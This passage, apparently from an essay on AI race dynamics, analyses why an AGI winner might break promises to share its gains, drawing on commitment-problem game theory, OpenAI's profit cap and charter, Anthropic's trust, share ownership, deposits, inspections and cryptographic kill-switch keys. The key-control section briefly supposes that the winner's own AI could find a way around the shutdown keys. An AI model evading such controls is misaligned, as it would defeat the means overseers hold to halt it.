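If the pledge binds no one until every competitor signs, a single company could block it, for example because it thinks AI is safe or because its government forbids it to join. The contract also has to define who counts as a competitor, which is difficult because a new company can become a serious contender within a few years. And a company that is sure somebody else will refuse can sign for the good publicity without ever having to pay, so its signature would be weak evidence that it was willing to share.

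A lower threshold, such as signatures from all but the smallest competitors, would make the pledge easier to start but would bring back some of the temptation to stay out.

### Before and after a leader emerges

Companies may be willing to sign a pledge before they know who is ahead in the race, but regret it once they find out. Bova and colleagues therefore compare an early clause, which companies sign before anyone knows their capabilities, with a late clause, which they sign once everyone knows them.

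In the earlier example, the leader is ahead by 0.2 in a race with an enmity of 0.5. Without a pledge, it chooses a safety of 0.4 and expects a payoff of 0.4, while its rival expects 0.2. If d is 0.25, the smallest pledge that makes full safety possible is two-thirds of the prize. With this pledge, the leader gets 0.83 and its rival 0.67, so both have a strong reason to sign even though they know who is likely to win.

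In general, if the leader would choose safety s without a pledge, the smallest pledge that produces full safety is (1 − s)/(1 − ds). The leader also prefers this pledge to any other if d is at most 1/(1 + s). A late clause can therefore be better tailored to the race than an early one, which has to pledge everything to guarantee safety because the companies might turn out to be almost tied.

If the two companies had signed an early clause for the whole prize, each would get 0.75. The leader would like to reduce the pledge to two-thirds, but its rival would lose out. The leader would still much prefer the full pledge to no pledge, which would give it an expected 0.4. From such comparisons, Bova and colleagues conclude that companies rarely want to leave an early clause once they learn their positions.

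Their own formulas show that this is not always true. A leader with a big enough lead can be completely safe without a pledge, so the pledge only costs it money. In the two-company race with an enmity of 0.5 and a d of 0.25, the leader would prefer no pledge to a full one if its lead was more than 0.375, which is the case in about 66 percent of races. The conclusion holds more often in more dangerous races. With five companies and an enmity of 1, the leader would want to leave the pledge only about 10 percent of the time.

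These departures would reduce safety only slightly. In the two-company race, a leader wants to leave only if it would choose a safety level above 0.75 anyway. If every such leader could cancel the pledge, the average chance of disaster would be about 1.2 percent, compared with 22.9 percent if nobody had signed. The main losers would be the people who had expected the money. A pledge that allowed companies to leave during the race could therefore prevent most disasters but often fail to share the windfall, which was its original purpose.

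But all of this concerns what companies want during the race, when leaving the pledge would bring back the danger. Bova and colleagues do not show that a winner would pay afterward. By then the pledge has already made the competitors careful, and the winner no longer needs it. With a full pledge and a d of 0.25, the winner gets a payoff of 0.75 if it pays and 1 if it breaks its promise. In a critique that Cullen (2022) published under the title *Jan Leike*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike pointed out that a company in this position could rationally spend trillions of dollars looking for a loophole.

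## Why would the winner keep its promise?

Rivals who can see that a winner would gain by breaking its promise may ignore the promise from the start. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because one party could later gain by breaking it. Much of the theory comes from economists and political scientists studying why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

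### Why power makes promises harder to believe

A kidnapper who has lost his nerve wants to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would happily promise not to go to the police. But once free, the prisoner would have no reason to keep that promise, so the kidnapper doesn't dare release him. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) uses this case to show that people can suffer from being unable to bind themselves. It makes a similar point about companies. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges, and a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts. An AI developer that may become too powerful to sue has the same problem when it offers its rivals a deal.

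States have no court above them. The political scientist Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), compares them to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Neither can credibly promise peace, and the prospect of meeting again doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

Fearon also explains why a state might attack a rival that is growing stronger, even if the two understand each other perfectly and neither is aggressive. The declining state fears the peacetime terms it will have to accept once its rival has more power. Before 1914, for example, Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans so that Germany and Austria would not attack it. But everyone knew that a stronger Russia would be tempted to push further, so Fearon thinks the deal was not worth proposing.

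*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for such failures. Suppose two evenly matched states divide 100 a year, and a war would destroy a fifth of that forever. Each can expect 40 a year from fighting now. If one state's chance of winning is about to rise from 50 to 90 percent, it will soon expect 72 a year from fighting and will refuse any division that gives it less, leaving the other state at most 28. If the other state cares enough about the long run, it does better to fight now, even if its rival offers it all 100 this year.

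If the rising state's chance of winning were going to rise only to 60 percent, it could get 48 by fighting, so it could credibly leave its rival as much as 52, and the peace would hold. In Powell's terms, a deal fails when the shift in power is larger than the surplus from avoiding a fight. Here peace saves 20 a year, which is less than the larger shift, worth 32, but more than the smaller one, worth 8.

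In a race to AGI, a trailing developer has bargaining power because it can keep racing, which it may no longer be able to do once somebody else wins. The leader can offer it a generous share of the benefits in return for slowing down, but the more power the leader expects to gain, the less the trailing developer can rely on that offer.

### When paying is cheaper than cheating

A selfish winner pays only if it owes less than it would lose by breaking its promise. Suppose a company has promised 400 out of a prize of 1,000. This table gives invented figures for what a breach would cost it at two points in time:

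| | During the race | After a decisive win |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals speed up again | 200 | 0 |
| Lawsuits and fines | 150 | 30 |
| Lost customers, lenders and staff | 150 | 20 |
| **Total cost of a breach** | **500** | **50** |
| **Amount owed** | **400** | **400** |

During the race, the company would rather honor the agreement than lose 500. After winning, it is 350 better off keeping the money, even if it was sincere when it signed.

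The recipients might still get something, because the winner would pay them up to 50 to avoid a penalty of 50, and they might settle for that rather than get nothing. A commitment is weak if the person who could enforce it would gain by letting it go. Schelling noticed this weakness in binding contracts. In his example, a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house makes a bet that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The bet seems to force the seller to accept $16,000, but the seller can offer whoever took the other side a modest sum to cancel it.

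Economic growth could make the problem worse. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that sums that seem enormous today may look trivial if AI greatly expands the economy. If the prize in the example turned out to be 100,000 instead of 1,000, the company would owe 40,000, and even the full penalty of 500 would not make it pay.

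A winner that cares about the recipients has less to gain from breaking its promise. If a company values a donated dollar at 75 cents, giving away 400 is equivalent to losing 100, which is still more than the penalty of 50. The company would pay only if it valued a donated dollar at more than 87.5 cents.

A promise to share is easier to believe when the share is small. In the earlier examples, diminishing returns to wealth lowered the share needed for mutual caution from 29 to 1.5 percent. If the prize is 1,000 and the penalty for breaking the promise is 50, the winner would pay the smaller share, 15, but not the larger one, 290. Diminishing returns therefore make sharing more credible as well as more valuable, at least among developers who fear disaster enough for a small share to matter.

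### How doubt changes the race

In the earlier race for a prize of 100, a developer facing a careful rival does better by being careful too if the loser's share, s, is more than 2/7. This assumes that the winner pays. If the developers think a winner will pay with probability k, the loser's expected share is only ks, and this has to be more than 2/7. If the promised share is 40 percent, k has to be above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

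If k is lower, the developers rush and the agreement fails long before anyone has had a chance to break it.

This calculation assumes that each developer has the same doubts about itself as about its rival. A developer that is certain it would keep its promise needs less trust in its rival. It expects 42 from rushing alone and 30 + 20k from being careful, so 60 percent confidence is enough. A developer that secretly plans to keep everything expects 70 from rushing and 50 + 20k from being careful. The second amount never exceeds 70, so even complete trust in its rival gives it no reason to prefer caution.

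Promising a larger share can make up for some doubt about whether the winner will keep its word, but it also gives the winner more to gain by cheating. Suppose the penalty for a breach is equally likely to be any amount between nothing and the value of the whole prize. A winner that has promised 40 percent then has a 60 percent chance of facing a penalty larger than the share it owes, so the promise is worth an average of 24 percent of the prize to rivals. A promise of 50 percent is worth 25 percent to them, and a promise of 60 percent is worth 24 again. No promise is worth the 29 percent that would make caution worthwhile, so the developers would need a heavier or more certain penalty.

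### Sharing technology instead of money

The trailing developer can punish a broken promise itself by resuming the race, if it has stayed close enough to do so. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain of this kind, inspired by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The laggard stops pursuing one technology, and in exchange the leader shares others.

Two states accumulate AI knowledge over many periods, and one starts G steps ahead. In each period, a state can do research at a cost of 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν, and with probability φ it causes an accident or other failure that makes both states lose λ. Nobody knows how much knowledge it takes to reach transformative AI, the breakthrough that ends the race. Each new discovery at the frontier has a probability θ of being that breakthrough. The first state to reach it gains τ in every later period,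 and the other loses κ.

Each ordinary AI discovery also yields α per period. The states split this if both have the knowledge, and the leader keeps all of it if the laggard doesn't.

Without an agreement, the states may race until one reaches transformative AI or falls so far behind that it drops out. Under the agreement, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough to itself. If the leader ever fails to share or the laggard does any research, cooperation ends permanently and they go back to racing.

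Both states can benefit if only the leader does research and it shares its discoveries with the laggard. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard receives a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Accidents are also less frequent, because only one state is experimenting and the discoveries it shares have already worked safely.

Suppose the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race. The leader keeps learning and the laggard doesn't, so the gap grows until the laggard wouldn't race even without payments. The leader then stops paying. If that point comes at a gap of ten, the laggard will want to resume racing at nine, while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at eight. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so neither will sign the agreement. Paying everything in advance doesn't work either, because the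 laggard could take the money and keep racing.

Sharing technology avoids this because each transfer preserves the laggard's ability to race. The leader therefore has as much reason to keep its word in the hundredth period as in the first. Stafford and Trager find that sharing technology can work when payments fail if ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. If discoveries are rare, the gap grows slowly and payments may last long enough to satisfy the laggard, and in some cases only payments work.

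The bargain also depends on how far apart the states are in the race. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a researching state makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of completing the race. A leader working alone would therefore take 25 periods on average to finish. The winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.

| Laggard's distance behind | Laggard's choice | Leader's choice | Result |
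|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Race | Share | Race |
| 2 steps | Accept the deal | Share | Agreement |
| 3 steps or more | Accept the deal | Stop sharing | Race |

A laggard one step behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. A laggard three steps behind would gladly accept the deal, but the leader is no longer worried enough to offer it. The laggard then races anyway, because ordinary discoveries make the research worthwhile.

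Higher stakes can make an agreement easier. In this example, if losing the race means a loss of 1 instead of 4, no gap between the leader and the laggard allows an agreement. The laggard has less reason to race, but the leader also has less to fear from a race and won't share even when the two are close.

A wide gap is less of a problem if ordinary discoveries are worth little, because a distant laggard then drops out on its own. If failures are damaging enough, even a leader that is far ahead may keep sharing to stop its rival from experimenting. But ordinary AI is already commercially valuable, so a laggard may have good reason to continue no matter how far behind it is.

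The agreement doesn't always require perfect monitoring. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, though a failure would expose the research. The laggard may still prefer to comply if transformative AI is distant or failures are likely. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader has to hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. This arrangement is less stable, because an unlucky leader may have nothing new to share, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

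*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use benefit-sharing to secure international agreements, suggests a similar safeguard. China could initially halt its most advanced AI work without dismantling the program, and restart if the United States broke the agreement.

Such arrangements work only while the laggard can still threaten to restart the race. In Stafford and Trager's model, the game ends as soon as one state reaches transformative AI. The laggard keeps the ordinary technology it has received, but it has no claim on the gains from transformative AI and no further moves. The model therefore shows how a leader could keep its word during the race, but not why a winner would share its gains afterward.

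### Would the winner be beyond punishment?

The commitment problem is hardest to solve if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it dominate everyone else. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney thinks the only country to develop superintelligence would have a more than 50 percent chance of gaining such an advantage. By definition, other countries could not then punish it for breaking an earlier treaty. A commenter who had also studied the question put the chance below 10 percent, mainly because destroying a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons would be so hard.

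Suppose a winner with a decisive advantage never keeps its promise and a winner without one always does. On Delaney's estimate, k, the probability that the promise is kept, is below 50 percent, which is too low for a promise of 40 percent of the prize to deter rushing. On the commenter's estimate, k is above 90 percent, which is high enough for the same promise to deter rushing against a careful rival. Against such a rival, the promise works only if the chance of a decisive advantage is below 29 percent.

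There are good reasons to doubt that the chance is as high as Delaney thinks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that military strength depends largely on having many weapons, and robotics may advance too slowly for AI to manufacture them quickly. Staying far ahead could also be difficult. If extra computing power and data bring smaller and smaller improvements, pushing the frontier forward costs more than catching up. Followers can also train their own systems on answers from the leader's model. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the American security think tank CNAS, argues that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence. This would require AGI to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives.

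The main counterargument, made by supporters of racing, is that a small lead could become decisive once AI takes over AI research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether the gains from automating research would continue or soon run out.

Rivals act on what they believe, so fear of a decisive advantage could be enough to ruin an agreement. But uncertainty can also help. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. If the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, it sees only a one-in-eight chance of the worst outcome. It might accept that risk rather than start a war, especially if it expects to catch up later.

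A winner needs much less power to escape a promise to share money than to dominate the world. It only has to make breaking the promise cost less than keeping it. A company might manage that with good lawyers and a friendly government. Evidence that no winner would gain a decisive advantage is therefore more reassuring to a state that fears conquest than to a rival company waiting for its share.

### What could still hold a winner to its word?

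Parties that expect to deal with each other again have a reason to be honest. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives second is tempted to cheat. If they divide the sum into many small contributions and take turns, neither risks more than one contribution at a time, and whoever cheats loses the rest of the deal.

AI developers could build trust during the race by exchanging small amounts of money, research or access to their models. After the race, splitting the promised payment into installments would help only if the winner still wanted something from the losers. A winner that needs foreign factories, raw materials or customers might continue paying to keep them, but would have little reason to if its AI could replace them all.

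Reputation also matters to a winner that still needs others' trust. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. Foreign governments would be angrier but might have no way to respond. Patell and Guest still expect reputation to matter somewhat, since a country might prefer being an admired source of prosperity to ruling as a tyrant. They think this incentive is probably too weak to make a promise credible by itself.

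A good reputation is also weaker evidence of future behavior when circumstances change so much. The people in charge may leave, or may want different things once they have more power than anyone before them. Making large sacrifices to show goodwill doesn't prove that a state will keep its promise either. According to Patell and Guest, a state that plans to dominate the others gains even more by calming them than an honest one does, so it would be willing to make the same sacrifices.

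Domestic law is more promising when the winner is a company. Its government has police, courts and the power to tax, and might be able to enforce a debt of 400 even if the company's customers and rivals could not. But the government has to want to enforce it, and it may be much keener to collect money for its own citizens than to send money abroad, especially to a rival power. If the government has taken over the company or depends on its technology, the company's promise is only as reliable as a promise from the government.

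Disagreement inside the winning company or state could also help. Some of its employees, officials or investors may think it should pay, and it may need their cooperation. There is precedent for dissent on such questions, since more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 letter about competitive pressure. But employees have less influence if AI can do their jobs, and the winner of a race to AGI would be the first to have such AI.

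Internal divisions can also make a breach more likely, because whoever controls the AI decides whether to keep the promise by weighing their own gains and losses. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for its country if victory would help it stay in power. A ruling faction could break a promise to share for the same kind of reason. Suppose breaking the promise saves a country 400 and costs it 500. The country as a whole would do better to keep the promise, but a ruling faction that receives all of the 400 and bears only half of the cost gains 150 by breaking it.

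Fearon describes a remedy that does not depend on the winner's goodwill. A rising state can give away some of the sources of its new strength, so that its rivals have less to fear from its rise. In 18th- and 19th-century Europe, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains for this reason. An AI leader could likewise give its rivals enough power that it would suffer if it later broke its promise, but it would have to do so before it won, while it still needed their cooperation.

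## What could bind a winner in advance?

AI companies have tried to bind themselves with charters and profit caps, and researchers have proposed widely held shares, deposits, inspections and shared control of the AI itself. Many of these would work well enough against an ordinary company, but they might fail once the winner had become much richer and stronger than whoever was supposed to enforce them.

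### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, OpenAI (2019) announced that its first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the subsidiary. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that it had fallen to single digits.

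The cap on investors' returns was partly meant to make OpenAI more careful. *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that without a cap, the company might be tempted to capture ever more value and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. Investors who have reached their cap gain nothing if the company rushes to earn more.

But the cap was very high. A January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, cites testimony that the total was "north of $250 billion". The nonprofit would get a share of the returns only after that total was reached, and until then OpenAI's investors had as much reason to hurry as other AI companies' investors.

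The limits could also rise. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 for the right to receive up to $60 billion, and from January 2025 that limit was to grow by 20 percent a year. After ten increases it would have been about $372 billion, and after twenty about $2.3 trillion.

OpenAI warned in 2019 that it might change the structure as the world changed. In October 2025, it replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. It also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

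Here is how the two arrangements would divide the same gains, leaving out the warrant and assuming a fixed cap of $250 billion:

| Total gains of all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | Nothing | $65 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.75 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The cap is better for the nonprofit once total gains exceed about $338 billion. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, defended the change by saying that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is an advantage, because under the cap the nonprofit might have waited many years for money that never came. But the cap would have shared far more of an extreme windfall, the outcome that matters most in a race to AGI. The foundation's stake implies that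 the company was worth about $500 billion at the time, twice the reported cap. OpenAI therefore dropped the cap at about the point where it might have started to cost investors money.

### A promise to step aside

OpenAI also committed in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

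Such a promise could make a race much safer, since a leader can take full precautions if its closest rival won't try to overtake it. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and would judge for itself whether a rival was safe enough to help. Developers tend to think their own AI is the safest, so a company that didn't want to stop could easily find a reason not to.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out a new list of commitments that omits the Charter's commitment to step aside. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further, and says the company will be open about when, how and why its principles change. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the Charter was still on its website in June 2026, so a rival could not be sure which document applied. OpenAI has also rewritten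 its mission statement six times in nine years, most recently removing the word "safely" (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*).

### Who can enforce a founding promise?

A charity's founding promises have more legal force than a company's list of principles, because a charity has to use its assets for its stated purpose. Until 1964, only the attorney general could sue to enforce that duty in California, according to the ruling in Musk's case. Courts have since also allowed suits by people with a special interest in the charity, such as its trustees, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could sue as a donor. He had given about $38 million, and he kept the right to sue even though part of it went through intermediaries, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* explains.

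This list doesn't include rival developers or the general public. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but an ordinary person can't sue if it fails to. Charity law also gives no claim to a competitor that slowed down because it believed OpenAI's promises. Musk owns a competitor, xAI, but he brought this claim as a donor.

The ruling also gives one example of how people can be tempted after making a promise. In November 2017, days after OpenAI's leaders told Musk they wanted to remain a nonprofit, its co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in his private files that "it would be nice to be making the billions". After creating the for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property into it.

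No court has decided whether any of this broke a promise. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jury therefore never considered whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it two days later. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese, adds that Musk's side announced an appeal but months later had not filed one.

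The attorneys general of California and Delaware have had more influence. OpenAI negotiated with them for nearly a year before restructuring. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General's Office lists concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritize safety.

The foundation has strong formal control over the company. It appoints all of the directors and can replace them at any time. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that this power comes from a special class of share, so the foundation would keep it even if it sold its whole 26 percent stake. If OpenAI won and the foundation wanted it to share its gains, the foundation could appoint directors who would make it do so.

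It is less clear that the foundation would want to. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics in October 2026, counts nine people on the foundation's 11-member board who are also directors of the company, so they would have to discipline themselves. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, he had his job back within days, and a winner with a trillion-dollar business would probably be harder to overrule than OpenAI was then. The state could still step in, and Bracy reports that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation of the company. But that only helps if the company has not become too powerful for the state to control, and if the state would rather enforce the charity's mission than keep the winner's taxes and jobs.

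### Anthropic's trust and its founders' pledges

Anthropic has no profit cap. By its own 2023 description, it gave a special class of shares to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. The trustees are therefore more independent than most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors. But the trust's shares carry no right to profits, so if Anthropic won, the trust could press it to be careful or generous without having a windfall of its own to distribute.

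A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. This is a useful safeguard if the trustees behave badly, but it also lets the people who would gain most from keeping a windfall vote to remove an obstacle to keeping it.

Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had also pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The pledge covers only what they own, so if they held 10 percent of the company between them, keeping the pledge would share 8 percent of the company's value. The pledge would make rivals more willing to lose to Anthropic only if they liked the causes the founders chose.

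Both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, a Russian report citing Reuters, says that Brockman expects OpenAI to be ready to list in 2027 and that Anthropic will probably list before the end of 2026. A listing would make it much easier for Anthropic's founders to sell their shares, so it would be an early test of their pledges. It would also bring in shareholders who had no part in the original promises.

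### Selling the winner before it wins

Under Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, people and governments around the world would already own shares in the companies building AGI, so the winner's profits would belong to them without anyone having to decide to share. Breaking the commitment would require taking property from many owners, some of them powerful. Bostrom prefers this to a new institution because property law has been tested for centuries.

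Owning part of a rival makes losing to it less bad. If the owners of two developers each hold a fraction s of the other company, their incentives are the same as in the earlier race, where the winner handed over a fraction s of the prize. Bostrom suggests 20 percent as a possible limit for any one country. At that level, the race is still a prisoner's dilemma if every unit of wealth counts equally, but not if returns to wealth diminish strongly.

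An investor with equal stakes in every company would not care which one won and would want all of them to be careful. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are already such investors, and together they control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. But managers set the pace of research, and they often have most of their wealth and reputation tied up in one company.

Owning shares also doesn't guarantee a say in how the company is run. In Bostrom's illustration, a company could issue shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the others might be reserved for citizens of countries that accepted rules for responsible AI, except for some 1,000-vote shares for founders. If the founders held 1 percent of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, and everyone else had one vote per share, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes and could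 refuse to pay dividends for decades without breaking any promise.

Many people could not afford to buy shares. The richest 1 percent own almost half of the world's wealth. Bostrom replies by comparing his open investment model with an AGI project run by the American government. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. Open investment is slightly more equal, but both scores are close to maximum inequality. Bostrom hopes that charities and governments would buy shares for people who couldn't afford them, and that ordinary taxes would spread the profits further.

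The host government poses the greatest danger to foreign shareholders. It could nationalize the winner, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks an AGI company would be a more tempting target than an arms manufacturer, because it would have enormous profits and few workers, and voters might blame it for mass unemployment. He suggests that governments could promise in laws and treaties not to seize the company, and that the company could put some of its data centers abroad, where other countries could take them if the host broke its word. He also suggests selling shares to influential people at home, who would then have a reason to oppose a seizure.

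Like any fixed penalty, the loss of foreign data centers would deter a government less as the prize grew. Some of these defenses would also make it harder to share the benefits in other ways. For example, a promise never to impose special taxes protects billionaires from a windfall tax as well as protecting small investors in Kenya.

### Deposits and small steps

The bakers solved their problem by leaving money with a solicitor. An AI company can do the same with a trustee, but only with money it already has. In the earlier example, the winner owed 400, and breaking its promise would have cost it 50. If the company had been worth 100 before the race and had deposited that full amount, breaking the promise would have cost it 150, still much less than the 400 it owed.

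A deposit of the company's own shares doesn't have this problem, because its value grows with the prize. If a trustee holds 40 percent of the shares, they are worth 400 when the prize is 1,000 and 40,000 when it is 100,000. Since the trustee already holds the shares, the winner could cheat only by taking them back. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant also grows in value with the prize, but it pays out only after 15 years, which could be long after the race has ended.

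Even if a trustee held the shares, the winner could make them worthless. It might issue many new shares to its allies, or sell its AI cheaply to another company controlled by the same people. The trustee would need a veto over both, and courts willing to enforce it. Ideally, the trustee would also be in a country that the winner could not coerce.

Exchanging small amounts in turn, as Schelling suggested, would work after a race only while the winner still needed something from others. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, for example, so even an American company that won might need foreign suppliers for some years.

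Suppose suppliers deliver chips worth 25 to the winner each year, and the winner afterward pays 20 as a share of its gains. Cheating saves the winner 20 but ends the deliveries, which would have brought it a net 5 in each later year. If each year the winner has a probability q of still needing chips the next year, the future deliveries are worth 5q/(1 − q) to it. The winner will pay only if they are worth at least 20, which requires q to be at least 80 percent.

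If deliveries and payments are quarterly, each a quarter of the size, the winner needs to be at least 80 percent likely to want the next quarter's chips. It can meet that threshold every quarter and still be only 41 percent likely to need any chips a year from now, since 0.8 to the fourth power is about 0.41. Smaller steps can therefore keep an exchange going while the winner is becoming independent. Once its AI can design and build everything it needs, q, the probability that it will want more chips, falls to zero, and even very small steps can't sustain the exchange.

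### Checking the computers and the accounts

Rivals have little reason to rely on a developer's promise if they can't tell whether the developer is keeping it. Training the most capable models takes many specialized chips, which inspectors can count. If a company has 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the company accounts for only 2 × 10²⁶, it has to explain what it did with the other third of its capacity.

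Inspectors can also check whether the chips did what the company reported. The company could save regular records of its training, and inspectors could rerun a random selection of segments on a computer they trusted. If 5 percent of the segments had false records, rerunning 60 would give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. However, they would need access to closely guarded models and data, and they would learn nothing about a data center they didn't know existed. Evaluators working inside the company would be more likely to hear about such a center.

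Payments may be harder to check than chips. The Windfall Clause depends on reported profits, which a company can lower by spending its income on more data centers, so it would owe less while becoming more powerful. It could also buy from businesses that its managers own. *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another OpenAI director hold shares. Such a contract may be fair, but an auditor would have to know what a fair price was. A pledge of shares is easier to audit, since it gives the recipients a claim on the data centers as well as the profits.

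Inspections are useful only if somebody can act on what they find. Suppose it takes six months to turn a breach into a decisive lead. If inspectors discover the breach after two months and rivals need three more to restart their own projects, the rivals can respond in time. If automated research shortens the six months to three, the same response comes too late. After a decisive win, inspectors could only confirm that the winner wasn't sharing the benefits.

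### Keys to the machine

Joint control would let outsiders intervene as well as monitor. Bostrom describes a version in which several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centers. The machines keep running only if they receive enough messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries could stop the machines by withholding their messages, but five could not.

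The minimum number of key-holders needed to halt the system is hard to set. If two or three countries could do it, they could use the threat to extort money or sabotage a competitor. If it took eight of the nine, the host country could keep the machines running by winning over only one other key-holder. Key-holders might also hesitate to shut down a system their hospitals and banks had come to depend on.

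This is power-sharing, and in principle it answers the objection that nobody could punish a winner, because the losers could switch off the AI that makes it strong. But the host country has the machines and could remove the locks, buy chips without them, or copy the model to a secret site. The winner's own AI might also be very good at finding a way around the keys. Joint control therefore holds only if getting around it would take longer than the other countries need to notice and respond.

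Countries could instead develop AGI together in a jointly controlled laboratory, so that there would be no single winner. They have run expensive technical projects together before, such as the physics laboratory CERN and the satellite consortium Intelsat. Bostrom doubts that they would agree to this soon, or that a laboratory with staff from all over the world could keep dangerous models from being stolen. A joint laboratory also wouldn't stop anyone from starting a competing project unless a separate agreement prohibited such projects.

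### Which pledges are too expensive to fake?

Rivals also want to know which developers mean what they say. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies signaling theory to this question, where a signal is any visible action that others can use to judge a company. Rosenstock argues that a statement of good intentions can't signal them on its own, since a company can publish one without changing its behavior. Signals that require a sacrifice are harder to fake, but a company that sends them may be unable to keep up with its competitors.

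An expensive signal is not enough to show that a developer will keep its promise to share, because an insincere developer may gain more from being believed than a sincere one. Suppose two developers each have an even chance of winning 1,000, and each has promised to give away 400 if it wins. One is sincere and the other plans to keep everything. Rivals slow down if they believe a developer's promise. This is worth 100 to the sincere developer and 150 to the insincere one, which will keep more of whatever it wins.

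| Action | Cost to the sincere developer | Cost to the insincere one | Who gains by doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a statement of principles | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Make a sacrifice costing 120 | 120 | 120 | Only the insincere one |
| Hand over the promised shares now | 0 | 200 | Only the sincere one |

A pledge is useful if it costs little to a developer that intends to keep it and a lot to one that doesn't. Handing over the shares early costs a sincere developer nothing extra, since it was going to give them away, while an insincere developer loses a 50% chance of keeping 400. A sacrifice that costs both developers the same can attract the insincere one.

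An insincere company with less than a 37.5 percent chance of winning would hand over the shares too, because its expected loss would be below 150. An early transfer is therefore stronger evidence of sincerity when it comes from a front-runner than when it comes from a company that is unlikely to win. But if the transfer is irreversible, the company's motives hardly matter to the recipients, who have the shares either way. A company afraid of going first could make its transfer conditional on its rivals' transfers, as in an assurance contract.

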